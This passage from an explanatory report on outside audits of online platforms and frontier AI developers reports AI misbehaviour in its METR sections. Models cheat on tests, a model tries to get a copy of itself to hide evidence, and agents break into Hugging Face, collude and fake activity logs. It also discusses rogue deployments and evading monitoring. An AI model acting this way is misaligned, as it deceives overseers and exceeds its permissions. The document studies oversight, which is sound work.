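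Outsiders can't easily check this work. Platforms keep the annexes with detailed technical procedures confidential, and Albert describes the public accounts of methods and evidence as generally vague. PYMNTS relays a similar complaint that some companies black out key figures on content moderation in the risk reports they write themselves.

### How auditors and platforms respond

The auditors mainly defend withholding conclusions by saying that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Article 37 does allow for cases where an auditor can't form an opinion. But EY said that Meta had cooperated fully, and an auditor can always report what its own evidence shows. Albert suspects that the audit firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. X similarly said it rejected FTI's recommendations because they might conflict with the Commission's eventual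 decision. That is a fair concern about disputed points of law, but it doesn't explain why X failed to hand over a document it said existed.

Auditors have a stronger case when they point to the lack of settled standards. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the law's broad, subjective wording and says more guidance is needed. Albert agrees that auditors had no meaningful benchmarks in the first year and had to choose between subjective judgement and caution. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms.

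The Commission has begun to fill the gap for children's safety. In the first round, EY accepted users' stated age when it checked whether Meta was showing minors adverts based on profiling. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on the related duty to protect minors, which say that relying on users to state their own age is not enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but most companies now compare their measures with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

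Some third-round reports were still unpublished when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December 2026. The published ones included the report on Pornhub, which again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

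## How frontier AI models are assessed by outsiders

Developers of frontier models mostly decide for themselves whether to let outsiders assess a model, and they negotiate the terms with the assessor. By contrast, FTI could find Pornhub non-compliant because EU law sets the site's duties and requires the audit. Among the outsiders that assess frontier models, METR, a research non-profit, mainly tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tests whether models deceive the people they work for. Government institutes in the UK and the US look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to bypass the developer's safeguards.

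METR has been wary of calling its assessments audits. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight.

### An assessment before release

The details vary, but most assessments go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on what to test, for how long and with what access. The assessor normally signs a nondisclosure agreement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers on a project know which developer they are working with.
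2. The developer gives the assessor access to a nearly finished model, usually through an API. It may add a version without safeguards, or the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.
3. The assessor runs its tests. For AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used hacking puzzles and simulated attacks with many steps.
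4. The assessor tells the developer what it found, and the developer can change the model or its safeguards before release.
5. The developer reviews the assessor's text, at least to remove trade secrets. Some agreements also let it block conclusions that rest on confidential information.
6. The assessor publishes a report, or the developer prints a summary in its system card, the document it issues with a new model. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice not to release an early version, which had schemed and deceived too often in tests.

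When a developer fixes a model shortly before release, outside assessors may not have time to check the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes this happening with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration before release, so the public had only OpenAI's account.

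Outsiders can assess some models without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights.

### One report: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI had provided both the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It had also provided raw chains of thought and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

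METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

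METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these figures robust.

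METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends as much on OpenAI's figures and on extrapolation as on METR's own measurement.

METR also saw the model misbehave openly, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI had caught and reported these cases, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But clumsy concealment is easier to catch than skilful concealment. METR partly concedes this, writing that it might worry more about a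 future model that misbehaved less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Telling a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which assessments before release don't provide.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the assessment as "robust formal oversight".

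### Looking beyond one model

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. An auditor may therefore find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness" and want audits to cover whole companies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored agents. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment,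 but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements. They could still redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, partly because it depends on good relations with them. Readers therefore can't use the report to tell which company is the most careful. The GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, which came a month after the May report, still required OpenAI's approval.

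An assessor can also review the company's own reasoning. Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) examined that argument using unpublished material, and later issued an updated review with an appendix explaining the differences. Such a review is good at exposing gaps in an argument, but the company chooses which argument to put forward.

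### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an assessment before release would never have covered that model.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry by three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first offered two days at its offices, then invited the team back twice, for six days in all. The parties agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the question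 of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The outside team could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request data. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

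The extra visits changed the findings. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search. Until then, the investigators had believed that a name recurring in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work.

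With about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that the agents had used, the team established a good deal:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.
- Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group.
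- The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Many had impossible tasks, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.
- At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes that the team found were small trials.

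The figures for participation are the most reliable. To check for missing data, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to agents in their transcripts, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The findings on motive are less certain. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments) each, too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One copy failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have detected them.

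The agreed scope left out some of the most important matters. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised the company's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither. The team also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had wanted inquiries into serious incidents to explain how an agent's motives arose from its training. Without that explanation, an outsider can't judge whether the fixes will work.

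OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the team's private report had more than a hundred, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states that no other redactions were important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its claims.

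Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how valuable the investigation was. Some called the team too small and its questions too narrow, and one refused to call the report independent. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested compelling companies to grant it after severe incidents. Another thought the report was much better than having only the company's account. Both readers have a point. The investigators produced detailed evidence that embarrasses OpenAI, which suggests that the redaction right did not seriously weaken the report, but OpenAI decided which events they could investigate.

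### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues intend their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much they can rely on an assessment. The table sets out how the levels differ.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit could catch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems |
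| AAL-2, moderate | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews, for months | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, decisions and records of computing use, for years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion |
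| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Under the proposal, AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as checking whether the US and China are keeping an AI safety agreement. People from METR and Apollo contributed to the proposal, and both organisations could gain from greater demand for assessments.

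In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but acknowledged that some other fields would not call such work an audit. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol fits that level closely. Its *Frontier Risk Report* went further by covering internal models and monitoring at four companies, but METR relied heavily on what the companies told it. The investigators at OpenAI had access to some of the evidence expected at AAL-2, including raw records and staff interviews, but only for six days and one incident. The best work of 2026 has therefore gone beyond AAL-1 in places without reaching AAL-2.

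### The duties now arriving

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). From 2028, an independent third party must check each large developer's compliance every year.

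The audits apply to what Illinois law calls large frontier developers. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts the financial threshold at $500 million, which California applies to annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds used by California and New York. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

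Each large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Internal use matters because the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results.

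Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In California and New York, whose laws were the model for Illinois's, the attorney general also enforces the law.

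The law sets the topics the framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was weak, much as auditors of online platforms have accepted the platforms' own benchmarks. Auditors have little else to measure a company against. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, calls the federal government's voluntary framework of 2023 the only generally recognised one for AI risk. California is creating a registry of AI auditors and Virginia is studying whether to license them.

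Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't set a pass mark. Full reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

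SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 and agreed to deadlines in early December. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

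The list of deadlines doesn't specify when the auditors must finish, what they should examine, what access they need or whether they will publish anything, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Each company sets its own minimum standards, which are due a month later. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so the companies will have to hire someone else unless it changes that policy.

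### Should audits stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary audits is that the methods are still changing fast. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on one choice about how to count. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, that choice would have decided whether OpenAI could release the model. METR supports trying different arrangements before anyone creates a formal oversight relationship. Companies may also share more when they trust the assessor. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and it might have shared less with an inspector who could penalise it.

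The main argument against voluntary assessment is that a developer can refuse when an assessment matters most. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after an incident during AISI's testing, which is a reasonable precaution. But AISI had been allowed to test the earlier Mythos 5, and eWeek found no clear explanation for the difference. Companies can also switch assessors after bad findings, as X did after FTI's audit, and knowing this puts pressure on assessors. METR takes no fees, but its openness about the claims it left out shows that it feels this pressure too.

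A legal duty would not make the tests more accurate, and Illinois's audits could become a check on paperwork. It could still determine whether an assessor gets access at all, whether the company can suppress the conclusions, and whether the assessor has time to test the version that goes on sale, none of which depends on better tests. AISI knew how to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards but didn't have the chance to do so before OpenAI released the model.

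## Audits ordered by courts and carried out by regulators

Frontier developers can reject an assessor's terms, but a company that settles a government lawsuit has less freedom to do so. The government can insist on terms that specify what the auditor measures, what counts as a pass and who reads the result. Meta accepted such an arrangement in 2022 to end a US lawsuit over housing adverts.

### Meta's housing adverts

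In August 2018 an official at the US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook (now Meta) under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and filed a settlement at the same time. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts. It also paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act.

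An advertiser chooses who may see an advert, but Meta's software determines who does see it, partly by predicting who will respond. An advert open to everyone can therefore reach mostly one sex or race. The settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible audience, defined as users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days.

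*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works. Each time Meta could show a user an advert, it runs an automatic auction among the competing adverts. The system regularly measures who has seen a housing advert so far, then raises or lowers the advert's bids to reach more of the under-served group. The software that adjusts the bids receives the overall measurement but not the individual user's sex or race.

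The gap between the two audiences is called the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

The shares count impressions (the number of times an advert appears), not people. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advert for a flat, but over the past 30 days the women received 60% of the adverts shown to this audience. The eligible shares are then 60% for women and 40% for men. If the advert appears 680 times to women and 320 times to men, the variance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.68| + |0.40 − 0.32|) = 0.08, or 8%. Meta would have to move 80 of the 1,000 impressions from women to men to match the eligible shares. An even split would give a higher variance, 10%.

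Unlike New York's impact ratio, this measure had a pass mark. A set share of adverts had to stay within a variance of 10%, and a smaller share within 5%. These targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. From December 2023, among adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to be within 10% for sex and 81.0% for race. The table gives the race targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions and results from four of the outside reviewer's reports.

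| Four months ending | Within 10%: target | Within 10%: result | Within 5%: target | Within 5%: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| August 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 52.6% | 57.6% |
| December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in the table, though it met the late 2023 target for the 10% threshold by only 1.2 percentage points. The agreement allowed almost one advert in five to exceed that threshold.

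### How the reviewer checked Meta

Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. If they had failed to agree, the court would have chosen a reviewer. The court could also settle disputes over what information Meta had to hand over. Two missed reporting periods in a row would have allowed the department to begin a dispute procedure and, if talks failed, to ask the court for any remedy the law allows.

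For its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it tested Meta's sampling, race estimates and arithmetic on an artificial dataset with 10 million combinations of surname and area. It then recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each real advert, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. When it counted every advert with seriously incomplete or inconsistent data as a failure, the share of adverts within 10% for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

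These checks make an arithmetic error unlikely. But the exact match is weak evidence that the totals were right, because both calculations started from the same numbers. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no adverts of its own, so it had little means of checking Meta's counts of who saw each advert.

The researchers tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of adverts. The adverts in each pair were identical, except that only one was labelled as housing, which switched the system on. They advertised other things, such as a hair product and golf, because Meta may reject housing adverts that lack the label. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the adverts that used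 the system, which probably makes the system look more accurate than it was. Still, the results are good evidence that it changed who saw the adverts.

On average, turning the system on also raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%, and adverts reached about 10% fewer people for the same budget. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it. A landlord's advert could therefore reach a more racially balanced audience while fewer people of any race learned about the flat.

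The settlement's measure can't detect this, because it ignores how many different people see an advert. If the eligible shares are equal, an advert that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The targets also count every campaign equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of about 33,000 political adverts that a platform could exempt the largest 19% of campaigns, which account for 79% of all impressions, and still meet the 81% target for race. They don't show that Meta did so, but they suggest the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the adverts that pass and fail.

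The agreement had a four-year term ending on 27 June 2026 and doesn't require Meta to run the system after that. The Justice Department's public page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last revised the page in January 2025, so the page has no results for the final year and a half of the term and no record of what happened when it ended.

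### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audits companies itself. Between August 2023 and May 2024, as part of its wider monitoring of the AI industry, it audited makers of AI recruitment tools that searched for candidates, screened applications, or scored people's interviews and games. The audits did not cover generative AI or emotion detection in videos. The ICO audited only companies that consented, so those with the most to hide could presumably stay out. It did not name the firms in its announcement, saying only that there were "several".

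The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes audits in which the auditors read policies and technical documents, interviewed staff, and compared what they found with data protection law. They covered the same subjects at each firm. This method can show whether a company tests its tool for bias, but it doesn't produce a new measurement of that bias.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others had gathered millions of people's profiles from job sites and social media, usually without their knowledge. One company told people it kept their profiles for a year, but restarted the year whenever it added new information, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another hadn't formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". Some providers tried to pass all legal responsibility to the employers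 who used their tools.

Several companies guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check for bias. Many of the firms audited applied the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, so wrong guesses can distort the result. The ICO said that such guesses aren't accurate enough to monitor bias properly, and that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. It told the companies to ask candidates directly.

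The Meta settlement, by contrast, depends on estimates of race from surnames and postal areas. There is a reasonable case for using estimates, since Meta doesn't store its users' race and estimates that are wrong about many individuals can still be useful for averages over thousands of impressions. But Guidehouse found that the measured variance changed with the confidence level required for Meta to assign a user to a group, so the ICO's concern applies to averages too. Asking people also has a weakness, since many applicants decline to answer, as in the 2025 pymetrics audit.

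The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. Accepting a recommendation is weaker evidence of change than implementing it, and the ICO gave two different accounts of implementation. In its press release, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies implemented its recommended actions. In the full report, it said it had followed up with certain companies that still had significant problems, and that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. The report's account seems more reliable, because one audited company quoted in the press release was still working on its actions.

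The ICO then turned to the employers that use such tools. More than 30 spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers are probably letting software make decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, and with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The ICO calls this work "not an audit or investigation". It wrote to the employers concerned and gave them a deadline to improve, according to the ICO's *Next steps*, and 16 have agreed to act. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) also announced a consultation on new guidance, but no penalties. The ICO has enforcement powers, so an employer that misses its deadline could still face action.

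### Outside assessments ordered by the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, often settles cases with orders that make a company hire an outside assessor for years. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The company had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request.

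The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But Facebook had learned in December 2015 that a researcher's app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public found out in March 2018 that the data came from tens of millions of people.

Much of the data had left Facebook before that assessment period began, so PwC could not have prevented the loss. But neither the public nor the FTC learned of it from the assessment. Facebook had designed the programme that PwC assessed. An assessor can find that a company's chosen controls work and still miss a risk they don't cover.

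The order did make a penalty possible. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating it, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. That settlement bars the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers say, requires it to gather and test its own evidence, and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, dealt more directly with AI. The company used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches led staff to accuse innocent customers. Two outside vendors supplied the technology, but the FTC brought its case against Rite Aid, which used it. The FTC filed the complaint and a proposed settlement in December 2023, and a federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024.

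The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition on customers for five years. It also requires a qualified, independent professional to assess the company's information security at the start and every two years after that, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition*. But secure systems can still misidentify customers. Testing a future system's accuracy would be part of a separate assessment, which Rite Aid would carry out itself after the ban, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment*. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so that test will probably never happen.

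The FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order by failing to maintain a proper information security programme. That order had required regular outside audits too, but, as at Facebook, they did not ensure that the company complied.

### What an authority adds, and what it costs

Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. This let Imana and colleagues compare the system's performance with and without an enforceable standard. When they labelled the hair-product advert as housing, Black users received about 43% to 44% of the impressions, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no label. They tested only one advert on three audiences, but the result suggests that the legal target made Meta use the system more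 effectively.

Companies that commission their own audits can usually choose a lenient standard or replace an auditor after a bad result, as X did. Meta couldn't lower its targets without the Justice Department's agreement, and the ICO's auditors didn't depend on the companies for fees. An authority with power over the company also received the findings. But an authority can still choose a poor measure or, as in the Rite Aid order, send its outside assessor to examine the wrong thing.

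Such audits also take a long time to arrange. Almost five years passed between the complaint against Facebook and Guidehouse's first report in June 2023. Each case takes up the time of government lawyers or inspectors, so authorities can examine only a few of the many companies that sell similar systems.

They also depend on what the authority currently wants to enforce. In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results. That makes another federal settlement like Meta's less likely for now.

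US states can still bring their own cases. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by states and territories over teenagers' safety online. Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026) reports that the settlement requires independent audits with publicly reported findings, and ten years of commitments on how Facebook and Instagram work. State attorneys general will have to enforce those commitments through several elections.

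## Who the auditors are and who checks them

Companies usually choose their own auditors, unless a settlement like Meta's gives the government a say. Several kinds of organisation do audits, and few laws set detailed qualifications for auditors.

| Kind of auditor | Examples | What it can do well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | EY, Deloitte, KPMG | Check records and controls against dozens of duties, under professional rules on independence | May lack the skills to test a model's behaviour |
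| Specialist companies | Holistic AI, DCI Consulting, BABL AI | Run statistical tests on particular tools | Usually need no licence, and often sell related services |
| Certification bodies | TÜV SÜD, DEKRA, Schellman | Check a company or product against a published standard | Can't vouch for anything the standard leaves out |
| Non-profits | METR | Design new tests for new abilities, sometimes without charging | Have few staff and rely on the developer's goodwill |
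| Academics | Northeastern University's team | Choose awkward questions and publish their methods | Rarely get inside access, and can't offer a yearly service to thousands of companies |

Accounting firms dominate the audits of large online platforms in the EU. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that the big consulting firms were not doing bias audits under New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144. Specialists do much of that work, and three of them produced more than half of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%. These are shares of published reports, not of revenue or of employers served, since many employers can rely on one report about a vendor's tool.

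All three companies sell more than audits. Holistic AI sells software for managing AI risks, DCI advises employers on discrimination in pay and hiring, and BABL AI trains auditors.

No single kind of auditor has all the skills a full audit needs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to judge controls and evidence. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the platform audits support her point. EY could check dozens of YouTube's legal duties but declined to give assurance on the design of its algorithms.

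### What New York's auditors described

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, the first months of Local Law 144. Some firms with published audits didn't take part, so the interviews are better evidence of the problems auditors meet than of how common each problem is.

Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on employers, but the vendor often holds the records and doesn't have to hand them over. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. For others, confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers blocked access. Another said some clients offered only a little data at first and gave full access after early results pointed to a problem.

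Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. The city's rules forbid auditors to infer this information, but interviewees said it still happened, often through guesses based on names.

The rules also left a lot of room for interpretation. Auditors had to help clients work out whether the law covered their tool, and many clients first asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. The guidance hardly covered how to choose the sample, and one auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The law barely defines who counts as independent, and some employers had another of their own departments do the audit.

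People in this market don't agree on what an auditor does. Groves and colleagues found four roles: preparing a company for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that an audit followed a proper method. Some firms combined several of these. One interviewee defended working closely with clients, arguing that a client with better-organised data gets a better audit. Two others refused to call themselves auditors because they believed auditors shouldn't give advice. They sold preparation instead, which they said was more lucrative.

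A firm that audits a client it has advised on data and controls is judging its own advice. For this reason, US law bars the financial auditors of listed companies from selling those companies certain other services. Good preparation probably improves audits, but a different firm can help the client prepare.

Groves and colleagues want standards for AI auditors and a body to oversee them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the US. The board doesn't inspect those firms' AI audits, so buyers can't assume that a well-known accounting firm's AI work gets the same scrutiny as its financial work.

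### When the client chooses and pays

A client can drop a critical auditor, as X dropped FTI, so an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to please the client. The auditor can do this without reporting any false numbers, for example by accepting a narrow scope that leaves out the riskiest product.

More competition among auditors doesn't necessarily make audits stricter. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more local competitors passed cars at a higher rate, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted to pass, so competing stations had a reason to be lenient. A company buying an AI audit it doesn't want is in much the same position as those drivers, but a company that wants to find its own faults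 will pay for a strict auditor.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to remove the conflict. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

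1. Each factory got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
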